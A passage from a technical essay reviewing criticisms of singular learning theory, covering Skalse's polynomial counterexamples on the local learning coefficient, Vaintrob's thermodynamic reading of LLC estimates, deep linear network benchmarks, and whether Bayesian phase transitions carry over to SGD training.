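The most detailed criticism is about generalisation, or how well a trained model predicts data it has not seen. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should predict new points badly, yet a network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits predicts well. Singular learning theory seems to explain the difference: the posterior gives more weight to regions with a low LLC, those regions contain simple functions, and simple functions generalise.

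In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argued that a low LLC doesn't necessarily mean a simple function. He attributed a Bayesian learner's bias towards some functions over others to its prior and its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the parameters. He concluded that because the theory abstracts away from both, it can't explain why one kind of model generalises better than another.

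His example is a model with 15 parameters that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The training data consist of one point, x = 1 and y = 1. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it. The constant is the more sensible guess, but Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lower LLC because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged. If θ₁ = 1 and the other 14 parameters are zero, any one of those 14 can vary alone without affecting the function. For the constant, the last five parameters must multiply to 1, and only θ₂ to θ₁₀ can vary alone. Some comments on Skalse's post quote an earlier version with the powers in the opposite order, which reverses this ranking.

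But counting directions this way does not give the LLC. With a single data point, the loss depends only on f(1), which changes at a constant rate with θ₁, so the LLC is 1/2 at every solution. If the inputs vary enough to distinguish all these polynomials, each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 whether or not its true value is zero, just as a²b² and the curve ab = 1 both gave 1/2 earlier. The LLC is then 5/2 for every polynomial in the model. Only the multiplicity m differs. It is 11 when the true function is x⁴ and 7 when it is the constant. In the free energy formula, this makes the penalty for x⁴ smaller than the penalty for the constant by 4·log log n, or about 10.5 at a million examples. The bias is in the direction Skalse said, but it is weaker than a difference in LLC would be.

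A smaller model illustrates his point better. Let f(x) = a·x⁴ + b³. If the true function is x⁴, the loss near a = 1, b = 0 grows like (a − 1)² + b⁶, so the local learning coefficient (LLC) is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the true function is the constant 1, the loss grows quadratically in both directions and the LLC is 1, so the more complicated function has the lower LLC. If we cube a instead of b, the model can compute exactly the same functions, but the LLC is now 2/3 for the constant and 1 for x⁴.

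### What Murfet conceded

Murfet was unsure which polynomial had the lower coefficient in Skalse's model, but he granted that some model with the property must exist. He replied that Skalse had a different kind of complexity in mind. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, measures the information needed to specify the function from scratch, whereas the LLC measures the information needed to refine a parameter that is already almost right. In the model with b³, halving a small error takes two-thirds of a bit near x⁴ and a whole bit near the constant, which is consistent with the theory.

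Murfet then separated two questions that people tend to merge. One is how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all. He thought the theory came close to answering it, subject to doubts about the infinite-data limit, the difference between SGD and Bayesian learning, and the condition of relatively finite variance. The other is why neural networks, among all such models, generalise well on natural data. On this he thought existing results were "far from" an answer, since the only ones specific to networks covered a few simple families such as deep linear networks. The theory does allow a restatement. Up to details that Murfet set aside, the expected error after n examples is

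G(n) = L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss at the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second quantity from Watanabe's theory. The puzzle becomes why networks trained on natural data have low values of all three. Murfet said he didn't know much about that. Skalse replied that Murfet had described his criticism better than he could have himself.

Other readers gave reasons to expect low LLCs and simple functions to go together in neural networks. One pointed out that the graph of a ReLU network with a single input is made of straight pieces. When two neighbouring pieces line up, the kink between them vanishes, and the parameters that set its position can vary without changing the function. A simpler graph therefore leaves more parameters free. Another reader imagined a network four units wide learning data generated by a network three units wide. The spare unit can be switched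 off in several ways, so the best solutions are more degenerate than they would be if the data needed all four units. These are decent reasons, and Skalse himself thought that low LLCs and simple functions almost certainly do go together in networks. But he objected that the reasons come from facts about networks, which someone has to add to the theory.

Skalse went further and argued that once those facts are added, the theory is unnecessary. In his account, the probability that random parameters give a function falls exponentially with the function's complexity, and SGD behaves roughly like random sampling from the parameters that fit the data. But one reader noted that the standard argument for this bias towards simple functions gives only an upper bound on the probability of complex ones. The bound holds for any simple map, including polynomial fits that generalise badly.

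By the end, Murfet and Skalse agreed on most of the substance, including that Watanabe's theorems are true but do not explain why neural networks in particular generalise. Murfet thought the theory's present value lay in helping to understand phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse also thought it might explain phase shifts well, along with grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Murfet accepted that some introductory posts had let readers believe the theory explained more than it does. That belief has lasted, and FAR.AI, which published the talk by Hoogland (2025), *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, wrote in a summary on one of its pages that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

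For interpretability, the dependence on parameterisation is much less damaging. A mechanism belongs to a particular setting of the parameters, and two settings that compute the same function can contain different mechanisms. Skalse's account predicts which function a network will learn, but does not predict which of the many settings for that function it will reach. The LLC can distinguish between these settings, as it did between Murfet and Troiani's programs with identical answers. A skeptic in a separate discussion asked why anyone would need to know which setting is likely in order to understand generalisation. Understanding generalisation may not require this, but a researcher looking for mechanisms needs to know which setting the network is likely to reach.

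Skalse's criticism does rule out a common reading of LLC curves, that a rise by itself shows the network has moved to a more complicated function. Learning the constant after x⁴ would raise the LLC in the model with b³ and lower it in the model with a³. The architecture is fixed during a training run, so comparisons between checkpoints still make sense, but someone has to look inside the network to find out what a rise means in that run.

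### Skalse's objection to the infinite-data limit

Skalse also objected that the theory applies in the limit of large datasets, where generalisation is no longer mysterious. Classical learning theory already guarantees that, with enough data, a wide class of learners will do nearly as well as the best function available to them. The puzzle is why networks generalise from small datasets. Murfet listed the limit among his open questions, and elsewhere in the thread he called the validity of the asymptotics an empirical matter. The free energy formula had worked surprisingly well for fairly small datasets in a toy model of superposition, a network that stores more features than it has dimensions. Whether the formula is useful for large language models at the size of their datasets remained open. Dmitry Vaintrob has developed a separate argument about finite data.

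Skalse gives an example in which valleys of low loss cross but the posterior does not concentrate at the crossing. The loss is min(|x|, |y|), and its best parameters form two crossing lines, as they do for a²b². On the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1, about 10% of the region with loss below a small tolerance lies within 0.1 of the origin in both coordinates, and this share stays at about 10% as the tolerance shrinks.

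The analytic loss a²b² behaves differently. If the tolerance is 1/n, the same small square holds about 42% of the low-loss region at a million examples and 69% at a trillion. The share tends to 100%, but extremely slowly. So even where the theorem applies, a learner with a realistic amount of data may often be away from the most singular point.

Skalse did not think ReLU units were a serious problem on their own, because analytic functions can approximate them. He worried about combining that approximation with the infinite-data limit, since the limit magnifies the fine detail that the approximation changes. His loss function is an extreme case, though. A ReLU network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next, so terms like a²b² occur in its loss too.

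### Two missing pieces

A commenter on the founding post of developmental interpretability made a broader criticism. They called the programme one of the most interesting in AI alignment, but would have centred it on generalisation instead of phase transitions, and thought the theory lacked two key pieces.

One missing piece is a link between SGD and ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable. The commenter suggested extending the theory to a learner that could be run in practice, perhaps a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which explores the posterior by taking random steps. The LLC governs how many examples a Bayesian learner needs, and some other geometric quantity might govern how many steps such a method takes to settle. Without such a quantity, the theory can't predict how long training takes. In the previous section's example of two regions, the posterior shifts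 from one region to the other near 4,170 examples, but that number doesn't show how long SGD would take to cross, or whether it would cross at all.

People's views on the gap between Bayesian learning and SGD don't follow their views on the theory as a whole. Skalse, a critic of the theory, considered the gap minor because he thinks gradient descent is empirically quite similar to Bayesian sampling. Murfet, a proponent, said in the same thread that he probably saw it as bigger than Skalse did. Hoogland told Filan that much of his group's work tests how far the Bayesian predictions transfer to SGD. That answers the objection with a research plan, which can succeed in particular cases without anyone establishing a general link between Bayesian learning and SGD.

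The other missing piece is an account of what distinguishes neural networks from arbitrary singular models. The commenter speculated that it might involve a universality property that explains why transformers, or something like them, work about as well as any architecture could, or a relation between the LLC of particular architectures and other measures of simplicity. The commenter, who would like the theory to succeed, thus came close to the question that Murfet left open in his exchange with Skalse. The commenter wrote that with both pieces, singular learning theory would simply be the theory for understanding deep learning.

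A writer who posts as kh sharpened the first of these complaints in *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, which followed conversations that were often about singular learning theory. kh argued that local methods such as gradient descent "strongly" do not find the global optimum. Runs from different random starts end with similar losses, which kh attributed to the law of large numbers. If a network has 10,000 separate things to learn and a 90% chance of learning each, every run will learn about 9,000 of them, give or take 30 or so, and no run will come near the best possible loss.

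If that is right, a theorem about where the posterior finally settles describes a place that training never reaches. This objection affects the local form of the free energy formula less, because that form compares regions around local minima and does not require any of them to be a global minimum. In a reply that kh reproduced, Simon Pepin Lehalleur argued that kh's overall position requires taking degeneracies seriously.

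### Whether strict phase transitions occur

In the founding post, Hoogland and colleagues named earlier work on induction heads in language models and on the toy model of superposition as two motivating examples. When Timaeus's founders announced the organization, they conceded that nobody yet knew how common phase transitions are in training. A reader of the announcement asked whether anyone had established that they occur at all in networks larger than toy models.

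Many networks have S-shaped loss curves, which are flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Physics defines a phase transition more strictly, as a switch from one favored minimum of an energy to another. The reader suspected that the curve for induction heads had a more ordinary cause, which is that several components have to develop together before any of them is useful.

The toy model y = a·b·x shows how this works. Let the true slope be 1 and start both weights at the same small value. The gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so neither grows quickly until both have grown. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the learned slope p = ab obeys

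dp/dt = 2p(1 − p),

which is the equation of an S-shaped curve. If both weights start at 0.01, the slope takes about 3.5 units of time to reach a tenth of its final value, and then only 2.2 more to reach nine-tenths. No posterior and no competition between regions enters into it.

Murfet replied with the founding post's distinction between transitions in the posterior, which he called Bayesian, and transitions during training, which he called dynamical. He defined a dynamical transition as one where a critical point of the loss strongly influences the path of SGD for a while, and then another does. The toy model has a dynamical transition, because training starts near the critical point a = b = 0 and ends on the curve ab = 1. He agreed that the link between the two kinds of transition is not obvious, and proposed looking for a Bayesian transition "standing behind" each dynamical one. At large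 enough n, the only real obstacle to finding one is that the later critical point must have the higher LLC, since the first two terms of the free energy formula allow switches only in that direction.

Researchers can check by estimating both coefficients. Murfet's group had done so for the toy model of superposition and was working on larger systems, including induction heads. He wrote that the existence of Bayesian phase transitions in larger networks was "not established yet", though he thought one could be reasonably confident that they exist.

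But his check is easy to pass. In any stretch of training where the loss falls and the estimated LLC rises, any two checkpoints will pass it, even if the network changed smoothly throughout. The check is informative only if both checkpoints lie near critical points, which has to be shown separately. The plateaus that Hoogland and colleagues later found in transformers are evidence that training there does pass near critical points, and therefore that it has dynamical stages. They don't show the posterior shifting from one critical point to another as the number of examples grows. The transitions in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* are changes in the posterior itself, but the models are tiny.

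Another doubt would remain even if strict transitions turned out to be common. One skeptic expected the behaviours that matter for safety to be spread over a large fraction of a network's parameters, and to develop either without any phase transition or through a huge number of tiny ones that average out into something messier. The skeptic also thought that every known transition takes up more than about 5% of training on a logarithmic time scale. A proponent answered that most transitions take relatively few steps. They can both be right, because the same share of a logarithmic scale covers more steps later in training. In a run of 100,000 steps, 5% of the scale could run from step 100 to step 178, which is less than a tenth of a percent of the run, or from step 10,000 to step 17,800, which is nearly 8%.

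Proponents also expect many small transitions, which is why Murfet prefers local measurements. Proponents and critics disagree about whether small transitions stay separate enough for a measurement restricted to one component and one kind of data to distinguish them. This is an empirical question that theorems about the posterior do not settle.

In a 2026 discussion of learning theory, one researcher argued that people should be skeptical of any theory claiming to explain large parts of deep learning unless it offers a clear new insight or interesting experiments. The researcher counted singular learning theory among the few approaches with such an insight, because it addressed degeneracy in the loss landscape, which older theory had ignored. Another participant answered that these insights are much older and in general have nothing to do with singularities. If so, good measurements of degeneracy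 would do little to support singular learning theory in particular, even though it inspired them.

### Where the objections land

Skalse's polynomials refute one version of step 4, the claim that degeneracy reflects implementation. That version equates a low LLC with a simple function, and the version about mechanisms remains open. His objections about infinite data and analytic losses apply to step 1, since the posterior's behaviour in the limit may not be a guide to its behaviour at realistic n. The lack of a link to SGD and kh's point about global optima are both objections to step 2. The theory also lacks an account of what is special about networks, which weakens step 4 further, because a link between geometry and algorithm in one kind of singular model need not hold in another. The doubt about strict phase transitions applies to steps 1 and 2 together, because the theory permits such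 transitions but someone still has to show that they happen in real networks and that stages of training correspond to them. None of these critics directly disputes step 3, the claim that the estimates measure the right degeneracy.

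## The case for keeping the measurements without the singularities

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) argues that Timaeus and its collaborators measure real thermodynamic quantities, chiefly heat capacity and susceptibility, but that the infinite-data limit of singular learning theory (SLT) does not explain the values they get. He would like the field to describe these quantities in the language of physics and to stop treating each interesting result as support for an expansion around a singularity.

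Vaintrob assumes that training is Bayesian learning, or a mild variant in which a constant factor rescales each update, and he accepts that Watanabe's formula becomes exact for any fixed network as n goes to infinity. His objection would therefore stand even if SGD sampled perfectly from the posterior. He compares singular learning theory to the harmonic oscillator, the idealised spring that physicists use as a first model of many systems. Physicists can learn a lot from it about systems that are not springs, but they have to check whether a given system is close enough to one.

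### The estimate as a heat capacity

At temperature T, a physical system is in a state of energy U with probability proportional to exp(−U/T). The localized posterior has the same form if we take the empirical loss Lₙ as the energy and 1/(nβ) as the temperature, and think of the Gaussian pull as a container. The estimator is then

λ̂ = [E Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)] / T,

which is the average energy above the starting point, divided by the temperature. Heat capacity is the rate at which average energy rises with temperature, and it equals (nβ)² times the variance of the loss. As long as no loss below Lₙ(w*) is within the sampler's reach, λ̂ is the average heat capacity between zero temperature and T. A bowl-shaped direction contributes 1/2, as the potential energy of a classical spring does.

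These identities hold at any temperature and any n, and they don't require an analytic loss or a singularity. They involve the LLC only if the volume of low-loss parameters already follows its limiting law. In that case, if m = 1, the heat capacity and λ̂ both equal λ. If the two differ, λ̂ is still changing with temperature.

The physical vocabulary isn't settled. Plummer (2025), in *Thermodynamic Characterizations of Singular Bayesian Models*, uses "specific heat" for the second derivative of the free energy with respect to temperature, which measures the posterior variance of the log likelihood. He identifies it with the singular fluctuation ν, which appeared beside λ in Murfet's formula for expected error. But Vaintrob uses "heat capacity" for λ̂.

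Susceptibilities are exact derivatives too, so Vaintrob can keep most of the empirical work. He praises Baker and colleagues' result on susceptibilities and Timaeus's work on attention heads. He also cites his own paper with Nina Panickssery on networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In those networks, λ̂ tracked the length of a description of the learned algorithm and distinguished networks that generalised from those that memorised. In another post, *the generalization phase diagram*, he counts the serious experimental use of tempering (sampling at different temperatures) among the theory's most valuable contributions so far. He thinks none of these results depends on the expansion around a singularity being even approximately valid.

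### Why the limit might be out of reach

Watanabe's theorem applies to a fixed network as the number of examples, n, grows. Vaintrob argues that the formula's error at finite n can be huge because networks have so many parameters. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the prediction is exponential in some power of the number of parameters.

A chain of weights shows how this can happen. Let a model predict y = w₁w₂···w_d·x plus noise when the true slope is zero. Up to a constant factor, the excess loss is the product of all the squared weights, so the LLC is 1/2 and the multiplicity m is d. Suppose d = 100 and each weight ranges from −1 to 1. Multiplying so many numbers smaller than 1 leaves about half of the cube with an excess loss below 10⁻⁸⁶. The volume shrinks as the theorem describes only when n is far above 10⁸⁶. With a million examples and no Gaussian pull,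 the estimate would be practically zero instead of 1/2. Zero is still a correct heat capacity, because a million examples barely constrain where in the cube the weights lie.

The other argument is that exact singularities are fragile. The theorem depends on the singularities of the true population loss, so it guarantees nothing about an idealised loss that differs slightly from the true one for reasons unrelated to n. Vaintrob's examples of such differences include the gap between a discrete and a continuous Fourier transform, the error when sigmoid units approximate a polynomial, and limited numerical precision. Loss functions with nontrivial singularities form a set of measure zero, so a small random change almost always removes the singularities. He therefore expects the true limit to look like that of a regular model, apart from small corrections for symmetries of the architecture.

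Those corrections are small in a ReLU network. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, so each unit contributes one direction along which the loss is constant. With a thousand hidden units and a million weights, this lowers the LLC from 500,000 to 499,500. But in deep linear networks, symmetry accounts for most of the degeneracy, which affects what tests on them can show.

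Vaintrob himself says that the two arguments aren't strong on their own. Theories of complex systems often allow for exponentially long waits that never happen in practice. He concludes only that nobody should assume by default that the limit applies, and that it is "true but boring" to say singular learning theory is mathematically correct for realistic models.

### A singularity that is only approximate

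A loss with one parameter shows what a small mismatch does. Let the excess loss be

K(w) = w⁴ + δw², with δ = 0.01.

The LLC would be 1/4 without the second term, but that term is quadratic and dominates close enough to zero, so the true LLC is 1/2 however small δ is.

The two terms are equal at w² = 0.01, where each is 10⁻⁴. When the tolerance ε is well above 10⁻⁴, w⁴ dominates and the width of the low-loss interval is close to 2ε^(1/4), as it would be if λ were 1/4. The change of exponent becomes visible only when ε falls to about 10⁻⁴, which requires sampling at nβ near 10⁴. With β = 1/log n, that takes about 117,000 examples. The table gives the estimate that a perfect sampler would return with no Gaussian pull.

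| Examples n | nβ = n/log n | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | 100 | 0.27 |
| 117,000 | 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 million | 72,000 | 0.44 |
| 17 million | 1 million | 0.49 |

This example supports Vaintrob because an arbitrarily small term doubles the true LLC but barely changes the estimate until n is large. If δ were 0.001, the estimate would change near nβ = 10⁶ instead. At 650 examples, 0.27 is a poor estimate of the true LLC of 1/2, although it is an accurate value for the heat capacity.

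A proponent can answer that the singular loss w⁴ predicts the learner's behaviour very well below about a thousand examples, even though the true loss has no such singularity. The geometry near w⁴ matters because the true loss is close to it. On this view, an estimate describes an effective data distribution, which omits differences too fine for the sampler to resolve. Vaintrob partly agrees, and thinks it is worth asking for which problems, and at what scales, a singular loss approximates the true one well enough to predict how a Bayesian learner behaves.

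The proponent's answer works here because there is only one δ. Suppose a network has many such directions, with δ spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁶ to 1. Each direction's contribution changes from 1/4 to 1/2 near nβ = 1/δ², so the average rises gradually over twelve orders of magnitude in nβ, and no single exponent describes the network anywhere in that range.

### Modular addition

Vaintrob uses two cases to argue that this sort of failure happens in models people care about. The first is a network that learns modular addition. He links to a paper without naming it, but a later post, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan's *Mean field sequence*, attributes the mean-field explanation of this task to Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023).

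Mean-field theory treats the neurons of a very wide network somewhat like particles in a gas. Vaintrob and Greenspan compare a neuron to a neighbourhood bakery. The economy is made up of such businesses and affects each of them, but one bakery closing hardly affects the economy. In this theory, the neurons together create a background that determines how each neuron behaves, so the background and the neurons' behaviour must be consistent. That requirement is often enough to determine the solution.

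For a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, Rubin and colleagues derive a posterior in which the neurons are independent. Each has incoming weights w with probability proportional to exp(−S(w)). For a single output,

S(w) = |w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/2N)·[ Σ_μ t(x_μ)·φ(w·x_μ) ]².

The first term is the prior's penalty on large weights. In the second, φ is the activation function and t(x_μ) is the network's average remaining error on example μ, divided by the noise variance σ². The constants σ_w² and σ_a² set the sizes of the first- and second-layer weights. A neuron is therefore more likely to have weights that respond to what the network still gets wrong. A neuron's weights depend on the other neurons only through t, which depends on the distribution of all the neurons.

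For addition modulo 401 with 1,000 neurons, they solved these equations numerically while lowering the noise variance, which has a similar effect to adding data. At high noise, the weights fluctuate around zero. Near σ² = 0.227, a second kind of neuron becomes likely, whose weights are cosines of the input number. Below about 0.175, only this kind matters. The average error falls by about 30% between those two values. The cosine weights agree with earlier experiments by Andrey Gromov.

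In Vaintrob's account, the typical network is a set of independent draws from one distribution over neurons, and its output is approximately right because errors average out over many neurons. The main contribution to the free energy is then N times the contribution from moving one neuron from its prior to that distribution. This is an entropy-like integral over the distribution of neurons, and it doesn't come from the volume near any one parameter w*. Vaintrob points out that such an integral can be irrational, while an LLC is always rational, but no noisy estimate could detect that difference. The more important difference is that this contribution grows with the width of the network, while the formula for a basin assumes a fixed network and adds a term in log n.

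The two theories are compatible because they take different limits. Watanabe's formula fixes the width and lets n grow, while mean-field theory lets the width grow. According to Vaintrob, the mean-field prediction holds, in a certain idealization, for n up to an exponential in the number of neurons, so singular learning theory would describe the wrong thing over a large range of n.

The experimental support is less direct than the posts suggest. Vaintrob and Greenspan say experiments have verified the explanation of modular addition to extremely high precision. Rubin and colleagues ran their detailed test, with ensembles of 200 networks, on a different problem, a target with a linear and a cubic part. The predicted distribution of weights matched the trained networks more closely as they scaled up the model. The networks also learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas the older Gaussian-process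 theory of wide networks predicts they would need about 500,000. For modular addition, the paper relies on the numerical solution and Gromov's results. Its approximation also averages over all possible inputs, which, as Rubin and colleagues note, removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. Vaintrob added the step from the paper's posterior to λ̂.

Even so, the case shows that a Bayesian theory can produce a phase transition and a recognisable mechanism without referring to a singularity. It doesn't show that mean-field theory is the right account of large models. Vaintrob and Greenspan say it makes no sense to ask whether real networks are in the mean-field regime, because the distinction between regimes applies only at infinite width. Some mechanisms carry over to finite networks, and one has to check which ones do.

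### Singular values without a gap

The other case is a two-layer linear network that has to reproduce a fixed matrix M as the product of two trainable matrices. A Bayesian learner's behaviour depends only on M's singular values, which measure how strongly M stretches different directions. If some of these are exactly zero, M has less than full rank, and singular learning theory makes a nontrivial prediction. The prediction holds only when n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value, so the nonzero values must be clearly separated from zero.

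Vaintrob connects this to real networks through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which typically adds a product of two thinner matrices to an existing weight matrix. With everything else frozen, part of that training resembles factorising a matrix. He notes that most of the singular values of real weight matrices follow a power law, with the i-th value close to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. He firmly rejects the idea that treating every value below some cutoff as zero gives the right free energy, even to first order, at any n. He adds that the singular prediction gets even the power law in n wrong.

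A rough calculation shows why a cutoff fails. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix M with α = 0.4 and nβ = 72,000, sampling perturbs each entry by about 1/√(nβ). A random matrix with entries of that size has singular values up to about 2·√(1,000/72,000), or 0.24. Only the first 37 or so singular values of M are larger than that. The 38th is 1% smaller than the 37th, so nothing justifies treating one as large and the other as zero. The threshold also depends on the size of the matrix. For a single number, the perturbation would be only about 0.004.

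Vaintrob considers this his more damaging case, but it is less finished than the other. He leaves out much of the mathematics, which he planned to publish later, and calls the reduction from LoRA to factorisation "sketchy". He also admits that the singular values outside the power law might be the ones that matter, or that LoRA might be a poor model of learning in general. The spectrum of a weight matrix also differs from the spectrum of the loss, although the study of Pythia-1B found no gap in that model's Fisher information.

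### Linear networks where the estimates are right

The best evidence against Vaintrob also comes from linear networks. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the known values, given by Miki Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks, in networks of up to 100 million parameters. The sampler's settings correspond to between 100,000 and a million examples, so the largest networks had at least a hundred times more parameters than examples. If having many parameters were enough to make the approximation fail, it should have failed in these networks.

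This comparison had a weakness because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the optimal parameters, and any of the networks that Lau and colleagues generated at random could have had a higher one. *From Global to Local* avoids this problem by constructing parameters whose own LLC is known exactly. Some are "special" points with the lowest possible LLC, in networks of up to 40 layers and about 100 million parameters. The others are "generic" points, which are usually less degenerate, in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because finding their exact LLC in larger networks takes too much computation.

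All five samplers could produce estimates that were right on average, but only at some step sizes. With SGLD, many chains diverged at the step sizes that gave the right average. Its estimates were accurate at generic points but consistently too low at special ones, so it exaggerates the difference between more and less degenerate points. Two samplers that adapt their step to each direction worked over a wider range of step sizes and ranked pairs of networks correctly more often, though they overestimated the LLC at generic points.

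These tests build in the assumption that Vaintrob disputes. To construct a special point, Hitchcock and Hoogland pick a rank r of at most half the width and start with matrices that have r ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. They then apply random changes of basis that preserve the rank. The target therefore has exactly r nonzero singular values and the rest are zero, a clean gap that a power law lacks.

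Aoyagi's formula gives an idea of how much depends on this. For N square layers of width d and a target of rank r, it reduces to

λ = d²/2 − (N − 1)(d − r)²/(4N),

up to a correction of at most N/16. Two layers of width 1,000 have two million parameters, so a regular model of that size would have an LLC of 1,000,000. At full rank, the LLC is already down to 500,000, because one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers without changing the function. No mismatch in the data can remove that symmetry. Reducing the rank to 500 lowers the LLC only to 468,750. If the 500 zero singular values were instead very small, the true LLC would go back up to 500,000.

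Most of the degeneracy in this benchmark therefore comes from a symmetry that Vaintrob's objection does not affect. Exact rank, the part he disputes, accounts for at most a fifth of the degeneracy, measured by how far the LLC falls below that of a regular model. Exact rank still lowers the LLC from its full-rank value by about 6% in this example, and by nearly half in deep networks with a target of very low rank. The close agreement is good evidence that a crude sampler can measure volume scaling in very high dimensions when the scaling is clean, but it is little evidence of how the sampler performs on targets whose singular values fall off gradually. Researchers could extend the benchmark to such targets, since Vaintrob says an exact formula for the Bayesian answer is available for two layers.

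Hitchcock and Hoogland point out two other limits. In deep linear networks, the LLC is always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of optimal parameters, so the benchmark includes no cases where higher-order flatness, like that of w⁴, makes it lower. The Gaussian pull lets the sampler move through all of parameter space, but the theorem assumes a bounded region. They conclude that their successful estimates are outside the setting of singular learning theory.

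Calibrating the estimator on more realistic networks will be difficult. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, notes that general formulas for the learning coefficient of networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions remain largely unknown outside some special cases. He derives upper bounds for a wider class, which could expose an estimate that is far too high. But he again assumes an exact singularity, because the network can represent the true distribution exactly and any surplus hidden units are perfectly redundant.

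The infinite-data limit is a good guide in at least one family of very large models, deep linear networks, but those results don't justify assuming that it describes an estimate from a transformer without evidence of a similar gap. A partial check is to repeat the estimate at several values of nβ, changing γ in proportion so that its pull doesn't cause a drift. An estimate that keeps changing hasn't reached the limit, but a stable one may not have reached it either, since the estimate for w⁴ + 0.01w² stays close to 1/4 for a long time before it rises. Vaintrob says that λ̂ does not level off as the theory predicts in the regimes of interest, but his post gives no measurements.

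### What an estimate at finite temperature supports

Without the limit, an estimate is specific to a particular nβ, γ and dataset, so researchers should report it with those settings. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari proposed a quantity called the learning capacity in 2023 and studied how it changes with the number of examples. Lau and colleagues describe it as a finite-data version of the learning coefficient. Plotting such a quantity against the number of examples can show drift that a single estimate would not.

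With a good sampler and fixed settings, a higher estimate at a later checkpoint means that perturbations at that temperature now raise the loss more, whether or not a singularity is nearby. Researchers can still use susceptibilities to choose training data, as Wang and Murfet did, because the calculation depends only on the posterior's local response.

But we can't infer the heat capacity at one temperature from a measurement at another. If we put the estimate into λ·log n to predict when the posterior will move, we assume that the exponent stays the same from the sampled scale down to 1/n. The estimate can also change when the LLC does not. In the example with w⁴, raising δ from 0.001 to 0.1 increases the estimate at nβ = 10,000 from 0.27 to 0.49, while the true LLC stays at 1/2.

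The argument for step 4 also weakens. Murfet and Troiani's relation between a program's errors and the shape of its loss does not depend on n, so a heat capacity could still reflect how a program works. But their bound on the LLC of an error-tolerant program, and the advantage that the log n term gives the more degenerate of two programs, both apply in the limit of large n. For a trained network, the link between heat capacity and mechanism therefore depends on experiments like Panickssery and Vaintrob's, in which researchers can compare estimates for networks whose algorithms they already know.

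## Whether a theorem about Bayesian learning carries over to SGD

Vaintrob assumes in the objection that training is Bayesian learning. Proponents can't assume that for step 2 of their argument. They need a reason to think SGD passes through the same stages as the posterior.

The posterior for n examples gives weight to every parameter setting at once and has no history. At n = 1,000 it is the same whatever order the examples came in, and most of its weight can lie far from where it lay at n = 500. SGD has a single w and repeats the step

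w ← w − η·∇L_B(w),

where η is the learning rate and L_B is the loss on a small random batch B. Its endpoint depends on the starting point, the learning rate, the noise from the batches and the number of steps. It can reach a region only by moving there a little at a time.

### Why training time is not sample size

The stages in Watanabe's theory occur as the number of examples, n, grows, whereas those in a training run occur as the number of steps grows, often on a dataset of fixed size. Repeated passes over the same examples do not increase n. If SGD did sample the posterior, a long run would settle into the posterior for the dataset's n, and no further stages would follow.

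Stages can also appear when n plays no part at all. Levine sets out a solution that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli found for deep linear networks. Take two layers, uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, and small balanced starting weights that line up with the patterns in the data. Each pattern has a strength s, which is a singular value of the correlation between inputs and outputs. The amount a that the network has learned of it grows along an S-shaped curve, as the slope did in the earlier model with two weights:

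τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the unit of time. If a starts at 0.0001, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 1 after 4.6τ and half of a pattern of strength 0.5 after 8.5τ, so the loss falls in two steps. The equation uses the population loss, which amounts to unlimited data from the start. A posterior with unlimited data would contain both patterns at once.

A Bayesian learner with limited data also learns the stronger pattern first. With noise of unit variance, it needs on the order of 1/s² examples to detect a pattern of strength s, so halving the strength roughly quadruples the number of examples it needs. The same change only about doubles SGD's training time. If a starts at 0.000001 instead, SGD takes 6.9τ and 13.1τ to learn the two patterns, while the posterior stays the same.

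When each example appears only once, the sample size n does grow during training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses this to relate SGD to Bayesian learning, setting n to B·S after S steps with batches of B trajectories. But this count leaves out the learning rate. At half the learning rate, SGD needs about twice as many steps, and so twice as much data, to reach the same point. The paper calls the exact relation between SGD and Bayesian learning an open challenge and uses the Bayesian learner as a source of predictions to test. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* explicitly does not equate sample size with training time.

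### Polygons in a toy model

The claim that SGD nonetheless resembles the posterior in its stages goes back to Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. They studied a network small enough to examine both processes. It compresses six numbers into two and tries to reconstruct them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each input has one nonzero number, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The network has 18 parameters, twelve in the matrix W and six biases in b. Each of the six columns of W is a vector in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss has critical points where some of these vectors point to the vertices of a regular polygon, with a particular length and bias, and the other vectors are zero.

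At the 5-gon, the network ignores one of the six input numbers. In a variant called 5⁺, the network still has no weight vector for that number, but a positive bias makes it output the number's average, 1/12.

| Critical point | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
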